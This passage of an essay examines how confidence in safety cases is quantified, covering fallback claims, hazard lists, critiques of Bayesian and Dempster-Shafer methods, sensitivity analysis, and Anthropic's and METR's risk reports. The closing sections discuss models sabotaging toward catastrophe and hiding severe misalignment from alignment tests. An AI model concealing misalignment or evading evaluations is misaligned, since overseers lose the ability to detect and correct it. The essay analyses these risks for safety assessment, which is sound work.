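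Strigini adds that safety analyses often contain material that could support a fallback. This material would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it, and he thinks they are right. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (2025), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini find that evidence for even modest levels of safety can improve the bound during early operation. The benefit is temporary, because experience eventually rules out the same bad systems that the fallback does. With the numbers above, a 1% fallback stops making a difference after about 100 failure-free uses.

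A fallback may be wrong too. In that case developers can add another, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call the result a chain of claims. Each claim in the chain is weaker than the one before and comes with a probability of being true if the previous ones are false. For two claims and a final limit q₃ that holds whatever happens, the bound is

p₁q₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂q₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)q₃

If the assessors are only 95% confident in the fallback claim that harm is at most 1% likely, and harm is certain when both claims are false, the bound rises from 0.06% to 0.31%. If a third argument shows that harm is at most 10% likely even when both are false, the bound falls to 0.08%.

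The safety analysis for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider works like this, although it gives no probabilities. Ord and colleagues describe its three arguments, the first of which is that any black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous, and known physics suggests that it couldn't. If that is wrong too, the black hole would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet would otherwise last, or belong to a kind that would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago.

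Confidence in a fallback must be judged assuming the main claim is false, and may then be much lower than it first seems. Suppose a developer's main claim is that its AI can't help attackers, and the fallback is that it can help only with minor attacks. If both rest on the same evaluations, whatever made the evaluators miss one ability could have made them miss the serious ones too. A fallback based on checking customers' identities before giving them access would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

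### Hazards that nobody listed

Fallbacks are especially useful against hazards missing from the list, because developers can't address those one by one in their argument. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis as support for the claim that a list is complete. Such evidence is reasonable for a new reactor that resembles old ones, but weaker for frontier AI, where nobody knows how much a diligent search tends to miss.

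Bloomfield and Rushby allow developers who divide an argument by hazard to add a last category for "everything else". This makes the list of hazards complete by definition, but assessors then need a probability that the system will handle everything else, without knowing what that includes.

Two teams working separately could give a rough estimate of how many hazards have been missed. If each finds 20 hazards and 16 are on both lists, each team has found 80% of the other's hazards. If that is also its success rate overall, there are about 25 hazards in total. The teams have found 24 between them, so about one is missing. This estimate will be too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to see, and those are the ones most likely to cause trouble. People with a different outlook can help find them. Barrett and colleagues cite a case in which external reviewers of a missile defence system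 found a risk of accidental launch, partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

The cyber safety case relies on monitoring to detect new kinds of attack after release, because nobody can test whether an AI could carry out a kind of attack that nobody has thought of yet. Barrett and colleagues suppose that some doubt remains about whether monitoring would detect an attack within one day. Assurance 2.0 lets developers accept such doubt only if they show that the risk is small. They therefore have to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much damage it could do, even though they chose monitoring because they couldn't describe these attacks.

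Barrett and colleagues expect the same difficulty with other AI risks, and their own checklist for safety cases has it too. For "unknown unknowns", they recommend admitting the limits of the evidence and planning to monitor unforeseen risks, but the developers had doubts about that monitoring.

Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience as a possible solution. A hospital that can restore all its systems from offline backups within a day will limit the damage from many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has invented yet. A claim that the hospital can do this could serve as a fallback for the monitoring, because it does not depend on listing every cause of harm. It would still not cover attacks that do damage in other ways, such as stealing patients' records.

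But AI developers don't run the hospitals. Barrett and colleagues propose a separate category, "contextual doubt", for uncertainties that affect safety but are outside the developer's control. To use resilience as a fallback, a developer would need evidence about the backups of thousands of organisations and would have to keep checking that it was still accurate.

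## Whether methods for calculating confidence have been shown to work

Researchers had been proposing ways to calculate confidence in safety cases since the 1990s, and in 2016 two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found no strong evidence that any of the twelve was accurate, and they got nine to produce implausible figures. Their study doesn't cover Assurance 2.0, but Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the study's main counterexamples.

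Graydon and Holloway found the twelve methods in fifteen papers, through web searches, alerts and references. The search wasn't systematic, because they wanted to examine as many methods as possible rather than count the papers for and against them. For each method, they recorded its inventors' claims and evidence. They then tried to reproduce the inventors' example and altered it to see whether the method would go wrong. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could easily dismiss a bad result as misuse of the method.

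They reproduced ten of the examples, at least in part, but often had to work out missing or incorrect details. One paper left out the inputs, which they recovered by trial and error. Another had typing errors in its equations, and a third contained a number that its authors confirmed was wrong.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

Five of the twelve methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, and one uses a weighted average.

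A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box stands for a claim or an event and arrows show which boxes directly affect which others. Assessors supply a probability for each box with no incoming arrows. For every other box, they fill in a table of its probabilities under each combination of values of the boxes that point to it. Software then uses these figures to calculate the overall probability of each of those other boxes.

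One of the twelve papers, by Hobbs and Lloyd, has an example about a product's safety manual. The assessors are 80% confident that the manual states the constraints on development and 80% confident that it states the product's scope. They then judge how likely it is, in each case, that developers have the information they need:

| Constraints stated? | Scope stated? | Chance of this combination | Chance that developers have what they need | Contribution |
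|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Yes | No | 16% | 60% | 9.6% |
| No | Yes | 16% | 40% | 6.4% |
| No | No | 4% | 24% | 0.96% |

The contributions add up to 80.96%, whereas the product rule would have given 64%. Unlike that rule, a network can represent partial support and claims that tend to fail together. But somebody has to supply the 60%, the 40% and the 24%, and the tables grow quickly. A claim with ten yes-or-no supports needs 1,024 rows.

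Dempster-Shafer theory lets assessors leave some of their confidence unassigned. For example, an engineer studying how component failures could combine to cause a hazard might put 0.7 on the claim that the hazard is rare enough, put 0.1 on the claim being false, and leave 0.2 unassigned. Her belief in the claim is then 0.7, and its plausibility is 0.9, which is her belief plus the unassigned 0.2. An ordinary probability of 70% wouldn't show how much of the remaining 30% reflects evidence against the claim and how much reflects missing evidence.

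To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their numbers for every pair of verdicts, discards the pairs that contradict each other and scales up the rest. Suppose tests of the same hazard give 0.5 for the claim, 0.2 against and 0.3 undecided. The pairs that support the claim add up to

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66

and the contradictory pairs add up to

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19

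so the combined belief is 0.66 / (1 − 0.19) = 0.815, which is higher than either source gave alone. These numbers come from a method by Ayoub and colleagues, who acknowledge that the rule assumes independent sources and that evidence in safety cases often isn't independent. Other researchers have proposed many alternative rules for combining sources. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory suits Assurance 2.0 badly, because assessors there have already dealt with evidence against a claim before they calculate anything.

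### One bad claim among many good ones

Ayoub and colleagues use Dempster's rule when several sources bear on one hazard, but average across hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended their example to 21 hazards, all with good evidence, and got an overall belief in safety of 0.801. They then supposed that engineers had set up the proof for one hazard wrongly, so that it proved nothing. Belief that this hazard was under control fell from 0.8 to 0.05, but belief in the safety of the whole system fell only to 0.765. In another variant, operating records showed that a catastrophic hazard was occurring far more often than the safety limit allowed, but overall belief in safety was still 0.777.

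Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold for accepting an argument, but they rejected one because its uncertainty was very high compared with the belief in it. By that standard, all three of these arguments would pass. Graydon and Holloway found that six of the twelve methods let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence in this way. They worry that engineers might use a good overall figure as an excuse not to investigate a failed test.

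Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would rule out such an argument before anyone calculated confidence. They say no assessor could accept a claim at 0.05 as true, so the case would be unsound, and the operating records would be a defeater that someone had to resolve. They concede that their own rules aren't very sensitive to one low figure among many.

The reply works for a claim with a probability of 5%, but less well for one at 80%, which assessors might accept as true because Assurance 2.0 sets no numerical threshold. If nineteen claims are at 99% and one is at 80%, a simple average gives 98%, but if all twenty have to be true, the conclusion can't be more probable than 80%. An assessor can still find the 80% claim at the bottom of the argument, but an executive who reads only the top figure won't see it.

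Methods that multiply confidence values have the opposite problem. In a variant of a method by Cyra and Górski, the assessors are sure that four hazards are under control, have "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The method rates confidence that the system is safe as "very low". It gives the same rating to a second system, where the assessors are certain about nineteen hazards but have almost no evidence about the twentieth. Graydon and Holloway find this implausible, because any threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first, which has only small, ordinary doubts.

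A result can seem implausible and still be correct. If twenty hazards must all be under control, and the doubts about them are independent, a 4% doubt about each gives a 56% doubt about the whole. The total would be the same if there were a 56% doubt about one hazard and none about the other nineteen. The two systems need different repairs, but they may well deserve the same confidence. Graydon and Holloway judged plausibility by intuition, which is unreliable for long arguments.

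### One system, two figures

A counterexample doesn't depend on intuition if it shows a method giving two different figures for the same system, since at least one of them must be wrong. Graydon and Holloway took the 21-hazard example with the faulty proof and redefined nineteen of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief in safety fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which made an acceptable argument unacceptable.

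The published figure of 0.079 seems to be a mistake. Three hazards remain after the merger, with beliefs of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555. Dividing their sum by the original 21 hazards gives 0.079. The corrected figure is still much lower than before the merger, for no good reason, but the argument would pass the same test as before because its uncertainty is only about 0.075.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler version, in which two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the developers split the first subclaim into ten and give each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived because arguments of this kind should divide naturally, and they add that confidence in the smaller pieces would change. For instance, each tenth of a test campaign supports less confidence than the whole campaign.

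That is true of evidence but not of claims. If assessors are 95% confident that ten hazards are all under control, they must be at least 95% confident about each one. To keep the average at 72.5%, confidence in each would have to fall to about 75%, which would contradict the original 95%.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer in their own weighted average. If the first subclaim had half the weight, each of its ten parts should get a tenth of that half:

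10 × 0.05 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

Splitting the claim then makes no difference. In the papers Graydon and Holloway studied, every example that weighted different hazards weighted them equally, and no paper explained how to choose weights.

### Doubting the list of hazards

Zhao and colleagues built a Bayesian network for a system with two known hazards. They assigned 90% confidence to the claim that engineers had eliminated both hazards and 85% to the claim that the hazard list was complete, and the network calculated 89.46% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. Confidence in safety was 89.996% when they set it to 99.9%, and 86.404% when they set it to 0.1%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misprint the 0.1% as 0.01%.) So someone who was almost certain that the list was incomplete would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

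All three results fit a simple formula, in which c is confidence in the list:

confidence in safety = 0.9 × [1 − 0.04 × (1 − c)]

In effect, the network assumes that an incomplete list matters only 4% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had called the table behind this assumption "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it in practice. The fault therefore comes from a number that somebody put into the network rather than from Bayes' theorem.

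Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the list as a side-claim and multiply by it. Confidence in safety is then 0.9 × 85% = 76.5% with the original figures, and 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%. With almost no confidence in the list, assessors would reject the argument as unsound. These results are far more sensible, but multiplying treats the system as unsafe whenever the list is incomplete, and a missing hazard may turn out to be harmless. If an incomplete list hid a serious hazard half the time, the original figures would give

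0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.15) = 83.3%

The same two judgements can therefore lead to 89.5%, 83.3% or 76.5%. To choose among these figures, assessors need to know how often an incomplete list has left out something serious, which they can't learn from logic.

Graydon and Holloway also found problems with individual methods. In one, assessors judge a hazard log by answering questions such as whether a different person checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. A log produced by two engineers known to be incompetent could earn top marks, because a record of their incompetence counts as information on competence. Another method considers how often failures occur separately from how severe they are, so it can't distinguish a system whose worst failure is one of its rarest from one whose worst failure is its most common, even though the expected harm is about a million times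 greater in the second.

### What evidence the inventors offered

None of the papers compared calculated confidence with how often the claims turned out to be true. Some appealed to the mathematics, for example by noting that Bayesian networks rest on Bayes' theorem. The theorem guarantees that the results follow from the inputs, but not that the inputs are right or that the network represents the argument properly. One paper listed four reasonable rules that its method satisfies, including that when all the premises have the same grade, the conclusion gets that grade too. Graydon and Holloway answer that other methods satisfy the same rules and give different figures.

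Cyra and Górski ran the only experiment. They divided 31 Master's students into three groups and gave each student five short arguments. The students judged how strongly each conclusion followed from premises whose strength the researchers had fixed. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their two ratings differed on average by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the rating scale. Their ratings differed from the method's results by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on average, so the method matched the students' ratings almost as closely as the students matched their own.

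That is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the students' answers to tune the method, and their papers don't mention checking it on fresh data. They also measured agreement with students, so if people generally overrate arguments of this kind, a method tuned to match their answers will overrate those arguments too.

In the other study, a survey, Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. However, the experts had no data on the method's accuracy, and some may have agreed out of politeness after watching the presentation.

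Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report also includes no trial of its method against outcomes, though it explains the reasoning behind each rule, works through examples and compares the method with earlier ones. Their replies deal with most of the implausible results, partly by relying less on the calculation and more on assessors' judgement of whether an argument is sound. That judgement needs testing too, because the calculation is protected from bad arguments only if assessors reliably reject them.

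More recently, Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, developed a method called Certus, in which assessors express belief in phrases such as "very high" and a small programming language combines them. He analysed how stable and sensitive its results are, whether it can handle large cases and what kinds of reasoning it can express, and he applied it in a case study. These are sensible first checks, but a method could pass them all and still be overconfident. Barrett and colleagues did compare their panel of simulated experts with real outcomes, but only on single forecasting questions, so their trial didn't test the step from leaf claims to a conclusion.

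Methods without probabilities aren't clearly better tested. Hafver and colleagues say they haven't yet validated their true, false or uncertain ratings on real cases. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes an earlier scheme by Weaver that rates confidence on a scale such as one to four. In Weaver's tables, two sufficiently different premises at level three can support a conclusion at level four, but Weaver offered no evidence for these tables. Another approach counts the defeaters that engineers have eliminated, such as "3 of 4". The count can be high even when the claim is probably false, if nobody has thought of the most important defeater.

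Graydon and Holloway argue that an untested number may still be riskier than an untested verbal judgement, because readers tend to trust it more.

### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, two had no opinion, and the views of the other three were unclear. The most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist.

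The practitioners' reasons for not using formal assessment methods included extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that are hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted. The extra work can be considerable. One of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway examined requires nine probabilities and a table for every step of the argument. Another requires at least 51 additional elements for each item of evidence. A safety case with 165 items of evidence, the most that Diemert and Weber counted, would therefore need at least 8,415 additional elements.

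Nineteen people are too few to show what the whole profession thinks. Neither their scepticism nor the approval of Nair's thirteen experts shows whether the methods are accurate. But the scepticism helps to explain why evidence is scarce, because nobody can compare calculated figures with later events if engineers don't calculate them.

### When experts assess the same system

A method can't be accurate if competent people who apply it to the same system get very different answers. There is little evidence on whether this happens with whole safety cases, but Graydon describes an exercise in which Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve experts to divide their belief among six ranges for one system's probability of failure. The experts then heard each other's reasoning and revised their estimates.

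Three of the twelve experts remained doubters and gave the system a very high failure rate. The average failure rates implied by the other nine still appear to have differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For example, if the most optimistic of the nine expected one failure in 100,000 uses, the most pessimistic would have expected one in 1,000 or one in 100. The optimist might then be nearly certain that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, while the pessimist would be fairly sure that it fails more often than that.

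The experts in this exercise judged a failure rate without an argument to divide into parts. A structured argument might bring experts closer to agreement by showing where they disagree, but it might also hide the disagreement if one team chooses the inputs and everyone else sees only the result.

### What a decisive test would need

Graydon and Holloway suggest testing repeatability first. Researchers could give several people the same argument and compare the figures they calculate. They could also ask separate teams to write their own arguments for the same system, to see how much the result depends on how each team divides the claims. Large differences would count against a method, but a method that always reports medium confidence would pass both tests.

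Accuracy is harder to test because testing it requires knowing which claims were true. Graydon and Holloway propose comparing past confidence figures with accidents and incidents, but accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. Developers also tend to improve a system whose safety case looks weak, so the versions with low confidence figures may never go into use.

A quicker test would use software that has already been released. Researchers could choose older programs without looking at how well they turned out, and collect the evidence that existed when each was released. Teams who didn't know how the programs had turned out would write safety cases and calculate confidence in claims that later use has settled, such as "this release contains no fault that can corrupt a user's data". The researchers would have to fix every rule and weight in advance. They should also ask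 experienced reviewers for an overall judgement of each case, because the inventors of five of the twelve methods suggested that their calculations would be more accurate than unaided reasoning.

Even a small test of this kind could settle some of the disputes about method. Suppose that one rule gives about 50% for each of 20 independent claims, and another gives about 90%. If 15 or more of the claims turn out to be true, the result favors the second rule, and otherwise it favors the first. Whichever rule is right, the test would pick the wrong one at most about 2% of the time. The rules for combining confidence often disagree by that much, so testing them on 20 well-chosen cases could be more informative than another round of counterexamples.

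## What confidence figures can be used for in decisions

AI developers can't wait for a decisive test of these methods before deciding whether to release a model. They could treat a calculated confidence as a real probability and compare it with a threshold, use it only to compare arguments, or choose not to calculate it at all.

### For and against using numbers

Supporters of absolute figures can point out that every decision implies one. Suppose releasing an AI is worth $100 million, but would cost $1 billion if the safety claim were false. The release is a good bet only if doubt about the claim is below 10%. An executive who approves it without stating a number still acts as if the doubt were below 10%, but others can't question her basis for that figure. Barrett and colleagues similarly describe a rational decision as one in which executives list the possible actions, value the possible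 consequences, assign each consequence a probability and choose the action with the best expected result.

People can also interpret the same words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which failed partly because decision-makers had different interpretations of the assessment that the plan had a "fair chance".

Opponents of numbers can reply with another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers were seriously worried about how rubber seals called O-rings would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty. A precise-looking figure can therefore lead people to overlook a good reason for concern that was left out of it. Most of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed also had a negative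 opinion of quantitative methods.

Neither story shows whether people generally decide better with numbers or without them. But Challenger's managers might have learned something by asking how much their estimate would change if the seals behaved worse in the cold, even if they didn't trust the original estimate.

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby stressed that the absolute values of confidence figures "carry little significance", and they wanted assessors to use the figures to compare different arguments for the same system, or different parts of one argument. Barrett and colleagues came to agree. The uses that Bloomfield and Rushby list for their newer method are still largely comparative.

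### Changing one number at a time

In a sensitivity analysis, assessors first calculate confidence with their current numbers. They then change only the probability assigned to one part of the safety case and recalculate. They restore the original number and do the same with each of the other parts. The parts that change the result most are candidates for further work.

With the illustrative numbers for the seven-day example, the product rule gives 17.4% to start with:

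| Part | Assigned probability | Result if this rises by 0.05 | Result if this becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 18.9% | 29.0% |
| Shutdown test resembled real conditions | 0.7 | 18.7% | 24.9% |
| Evidence for detection, shutdown within one day, or no delays | 0.8 each | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Update within five days, or evidence for updating | 0.9 each | 18.4% | 19.4% |

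Detection ranks first in both columns, but a five-point improvement to any of the figures adds between 1.0 and 1.5 points, so the effort required may matter more than the ranking. If raising the figure for updating takes a week and raising the one for detection takes a month, the developers should start with updating.

Barrett and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing which defeater to investigate first. Developers begin with any that threaten the soundness of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes if they proved justified. For the rest, they calculate a score:

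score = (probability that the defeater is justified + impact on confidence) / effort

The impact is how much overall confidence would rise if the developers refuted the defeater. Each term can have a weight. For the defeater about attacks that stay hidden for weeks, Barrett and colleagues assume a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, which gives 1.38. For the one about managers ignoring the shutdown protocol, they assume 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8, which gives 0.85. The developers should therefore look into hidden attacks first.

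The calculated confidence hardly affects these scores, because the impacts are so much smaller than the probabilities. Without the impacts, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. A defeater with no impact would come first, with a score of 1.5, if it had a 90% chance of being justified and an effort of 0.6. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and advise developers to try different weights. Giving the impact ten times as much weight raises the two original scores to 2.58 and 1.19, but the defeater with no impact would still come second. Multiplying probability by impact, instead of adding them, would give that defeater a score of zero.

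The investigation can make the AI safer even if nobody believes the 17.4% figure. If new kinds of attack do stay hidden for weeks, the developers could reduce the AI's ability to carry them out. If managers do ignore the protocol, the company could let an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions.

### When a ranking survives bad numbers

Comparisons are only worth making if the ranking is more reliable than the numbers behind it, as it is when the assessors make the same kind of error everywhere. In the seven-day example, overall confidence is 1.1% if every doubt should be twice as large and 44.7% if every doubt should be half as large. Detection is the weakest part in both cases, and making it certain would help most.

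Independent errors in the confidence figures can change their order. Suppose each error has a standard deviation of seven percentage points, the largest spread between runs of Barrett and colleagues' simulated panel. If the correct figures are 0.6 for detection and 0.7 for the realism of the shutdown test, the assessors have about a 16% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. For detection at 0.6 and updating at 0.9, the chance is about 0.1%. Real errors may well be larger, because the spread between runs of the same model doesn't include mistakes that all the runs share.

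Ranking the parts of a safety case by confidence becomes less reliable as the case gets stronger. Suppose one part deserves 99.2% confidence and another 99.6%. The difference matters because the first is twice as doubtful. But if the assessors' errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point, they will get the order wrong about 39% of the time.

The priorities also depend on the choice of rule. Hafver and colleagues mentioned a gentler formula, in which a false side-claim leaves the claim above it at 50%. With this formula, the seven-day example starts at 38%, and making detection certain still helps most, raising the result to 54%. Under the product rule, the next priority is making sure that the shutdown test is realistic. Under the gentler formula, doing that gives 42%, while making the shutdown itself certain gives 44%. The developers should work on detection first under either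 rule, but they should be less sure about what to do next.

Developers can also ask how wrong a number would have to be to change their decision. Barrett and colleagues assumed that refuting the defeater about hidden attacks would raise the probability for detection from 0.6 to 0.85. Refuting it would raise overall confidence more than refuting the other defeater as long as that probability rose above 0.675, so the developers don't need to settle whether 0.85 is right.

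Comparing the confidence figures of whole arguments is riskier than comparing those of parts of one argument, because leaving out a branch raises the calculated confidence. If two teams write safety cases for the same AI, one may get a higher figure because it left out a branch. The comparison is fair only if both arguments are sound and support the same claim.

### Less evidence for less critical systems

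Engineers often demand less evidence when a failure would do less harm, which is called graded assurance. DO-178C has Levels A to E for aircraft software, and standards for industrial electronics and for cars have four levels each. Assurance 2.0 requires a sound argument at every level, but lets developers relax some thresholds for evidence and rigour.

Confidence figures can help developers decide which parts of a safety case to relax. Suppose a company has a seven-part case with 99.3% confidence in each part, which gives 95% overall by the product rule, and wants a cheaper version for an AI that only sorts internal mail. Dropping an expensive series of tests would lower two parts to 97% and overall confidence to 91%. Dropping a quick review instead would lower the other five parts to 99% and overall confidence to 94%. If the tests cost ten times as much as the review, the company may reasonably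 prefer to drop the tests.

Barrett and colleagues hoped that engineers could also use a confidence figure to decide when to stop collecting evidence. They thought this would be more useful for less critical systems, because developers of the most critical ones may need to make the maximum effort anyway. But after working through the seven-day example, they thought confidence in a complete cyber safety case could easily be too low for the figure to help with this decision.

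Comparing the cases shows that the cheaper one gives less confidence, but not whether 91% is enough. Aviation has decades of experience with its levels, so engineers have some idea of what each one achieves in practice. AI developers could argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this kind of claim, giving the example "the new system will be no less reliable than the old".

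Such a claim avoids the need for an absolute figure, but only if the old system was safe enough and the new one resembles it. It is poorly suited to a model with an ability that no earlier model had. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If a company accepts each new model as long as it is no more than 20% riskier than the last, the risk could be six times as high after ten releases.

### Putting the probability into the claim

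Developers can also make the top claim less demanding. They could claim that an AI has at most a Z% chance of causing losses above $X billion, or Y deaths, rather than that it poses no cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues suggest that assessors might be more confident in such a claim. It would also replace the vague word "unacceptable" with thresholds that people can check.

The seven-day example shows how this could help. The claim that monitoring detects *every* new kind of attack within one day is false if a single attack takes two days to detect. Suppose the developers instead claim that monitoring detects at least 90% of them within a day, and their record of 100 representative attacks includes two late detections. The record is strong evidence against the original claim. But if the assessors start by treating every detection rate as equally likely, the weaker claim has a probability of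 99.8% given that record.

The developers could then claim that staff finish the update on time in at least 95% of cases and that the AI goes offline on time in at least 95%. Even if these failures never overlap, at least 80% of new kinds of attack will lead to a shutdown within seven days, provided there are no delays between the activities. Suppose the AI makes at most two new kinds of attack possible each year. Suppose also that at most one in fifty of those that last longer than seven days causes losses above $1 billion, and that the others never do. The chance of such a loss in a year is then at most

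2 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.8%

Each part of this argument is easier to support than a claim about every attack. But the assessors must still be confident that all the parts are true, so the earlier arithmetic still applies. The argument now has at least nine parts, because the developers need claims about how often new attacks appear and how much damage they do. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needs about 99.4% confidence. Estimating how often unprecedented attacks will appear may be harder than supporting any claim in the original argument.

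The 0.8% also leaves out the risk that the argument behind it is wrong. With 5% doubt about the claim, the conservative bound on the total risk is about 5.8%. A fallback argument could lower that bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the probability in the claim itself when someone needs a number for the system. Developers can then use theories that fit the system instead of a general rule for combining confidence. Barrett and colleagues add that a numerical target may lead developers to improve the system's design as well as the argument.

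A developer could also keep weakening the claim until assessors were confident in it. "The chance of losses above $1 billion this year is at most 50%" might be easy to support, but it wouldn't justify a release. Someone therefore has to choose X, Y and Z before the developers know which values their evidence can support.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

In commercial aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that lifetime at about 10^8 to 10^9 flights, averaging 90 minutes each. The failure rate must therefore be no higher than about one in a billion per hour. This figure limits the failure rate, so regulators must still judge how confident they are that an aircraft meets it.

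Anthropic sets thresholds for its own models in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the third version relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that the company can change it at any time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A company that revises its own thresholds as its models improve has a conflict of interest, even though new knowledge can be a good reason to revise them.

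Even an honest company may accept more doubt than the public would. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion, but if the safety claim is false, a disaster would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $190 billion. Considering only its own losses, the company should release the AI if doubt is below 10%, but counting everyone's losses lowers that limit to 0.5%. A 95% confidence threshold would therefore satisfy the company but allow up to 5% doubt, ten times the limit for society as a whole.

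This is one reason why 95% may be too low for catastrophic harm. Another is that developers release many models. If confidence in each of twenty safety cases is 95% and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one conclusion is false. Many false conclusions would not lead to catastrophe, but the threshold for a single release should take into account the risk from all the others.

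How developers present the figure can also influence the decision. Barrett and colleagues recommend telling executives the chance that something will go wrong, because people take more risks when they hear the chance that nothing will. For example, patients are more willing to take a drug if their doctor says that 90% of people have no side effects than if the doctor says that 10% do. An executive should therefore hear that the safety claim has a 5% chance of being false, rather than a 95% chance of being true.

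Barrett and colleagues would also show executives the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and how much experts, including outsiders, agree. The calculated confidence in their sample chart is low. They think it might also be low in a realistic cyber case, and they expect the executive to ask why. They suggest that the most realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developers have tried to reduce them.

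### What AI developers publish

Anthropic has stated the main conclusions of its risk reports in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant this assessment to cover some future models as well. (METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.)

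In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse, which led it to revise an earlier assessment. A reader can't tell from "very low" and "low" whether the risk has doubled or increased tenfold. Anthropic could publish a rough ratio of the new risk to the old without committing to an absolute figure.

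Verbal ratings also make it hard to check what the claims imply together. Anthropic rates it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, and says harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 70% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail. Another reader might take them to mean 10% and 55%, which leaves a 4.5% chance, fifteen times as high.

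Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating with four claims, two of which rate such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". A stronger conclusion can be reasonable if the claims support it independently. But a model that could hide its misalignment would weaken at least two of them, the one about experience with earlier models and the one about Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic rates it only "unlikely" that its models have strong abilities of this kind. Suppose that means 10%, and that a model with such abilities has a 20% chance of being severely misaligned without anyone knowing. The overall chance of severe, undetected misalignment would then be at least 2%. Using numbers, even invented ones, makes it clear that someone has to decide whether 2% still counts as "very unlikely", which is easy to miss when the ratings are only in words.

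In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported the claim.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would give the answer "low" 80% of the time even when the risk was higher, that answer would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25, too little to change anyone's mind much.

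METR had much more access to internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low on July 15, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree that the risk was "low" and still disagree about something that might call for action.

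METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the misalignment risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If outsiders applied the same method to several developers at regular intervals, they could compare companies and follow trends even if the absolute ratings were unreliable.

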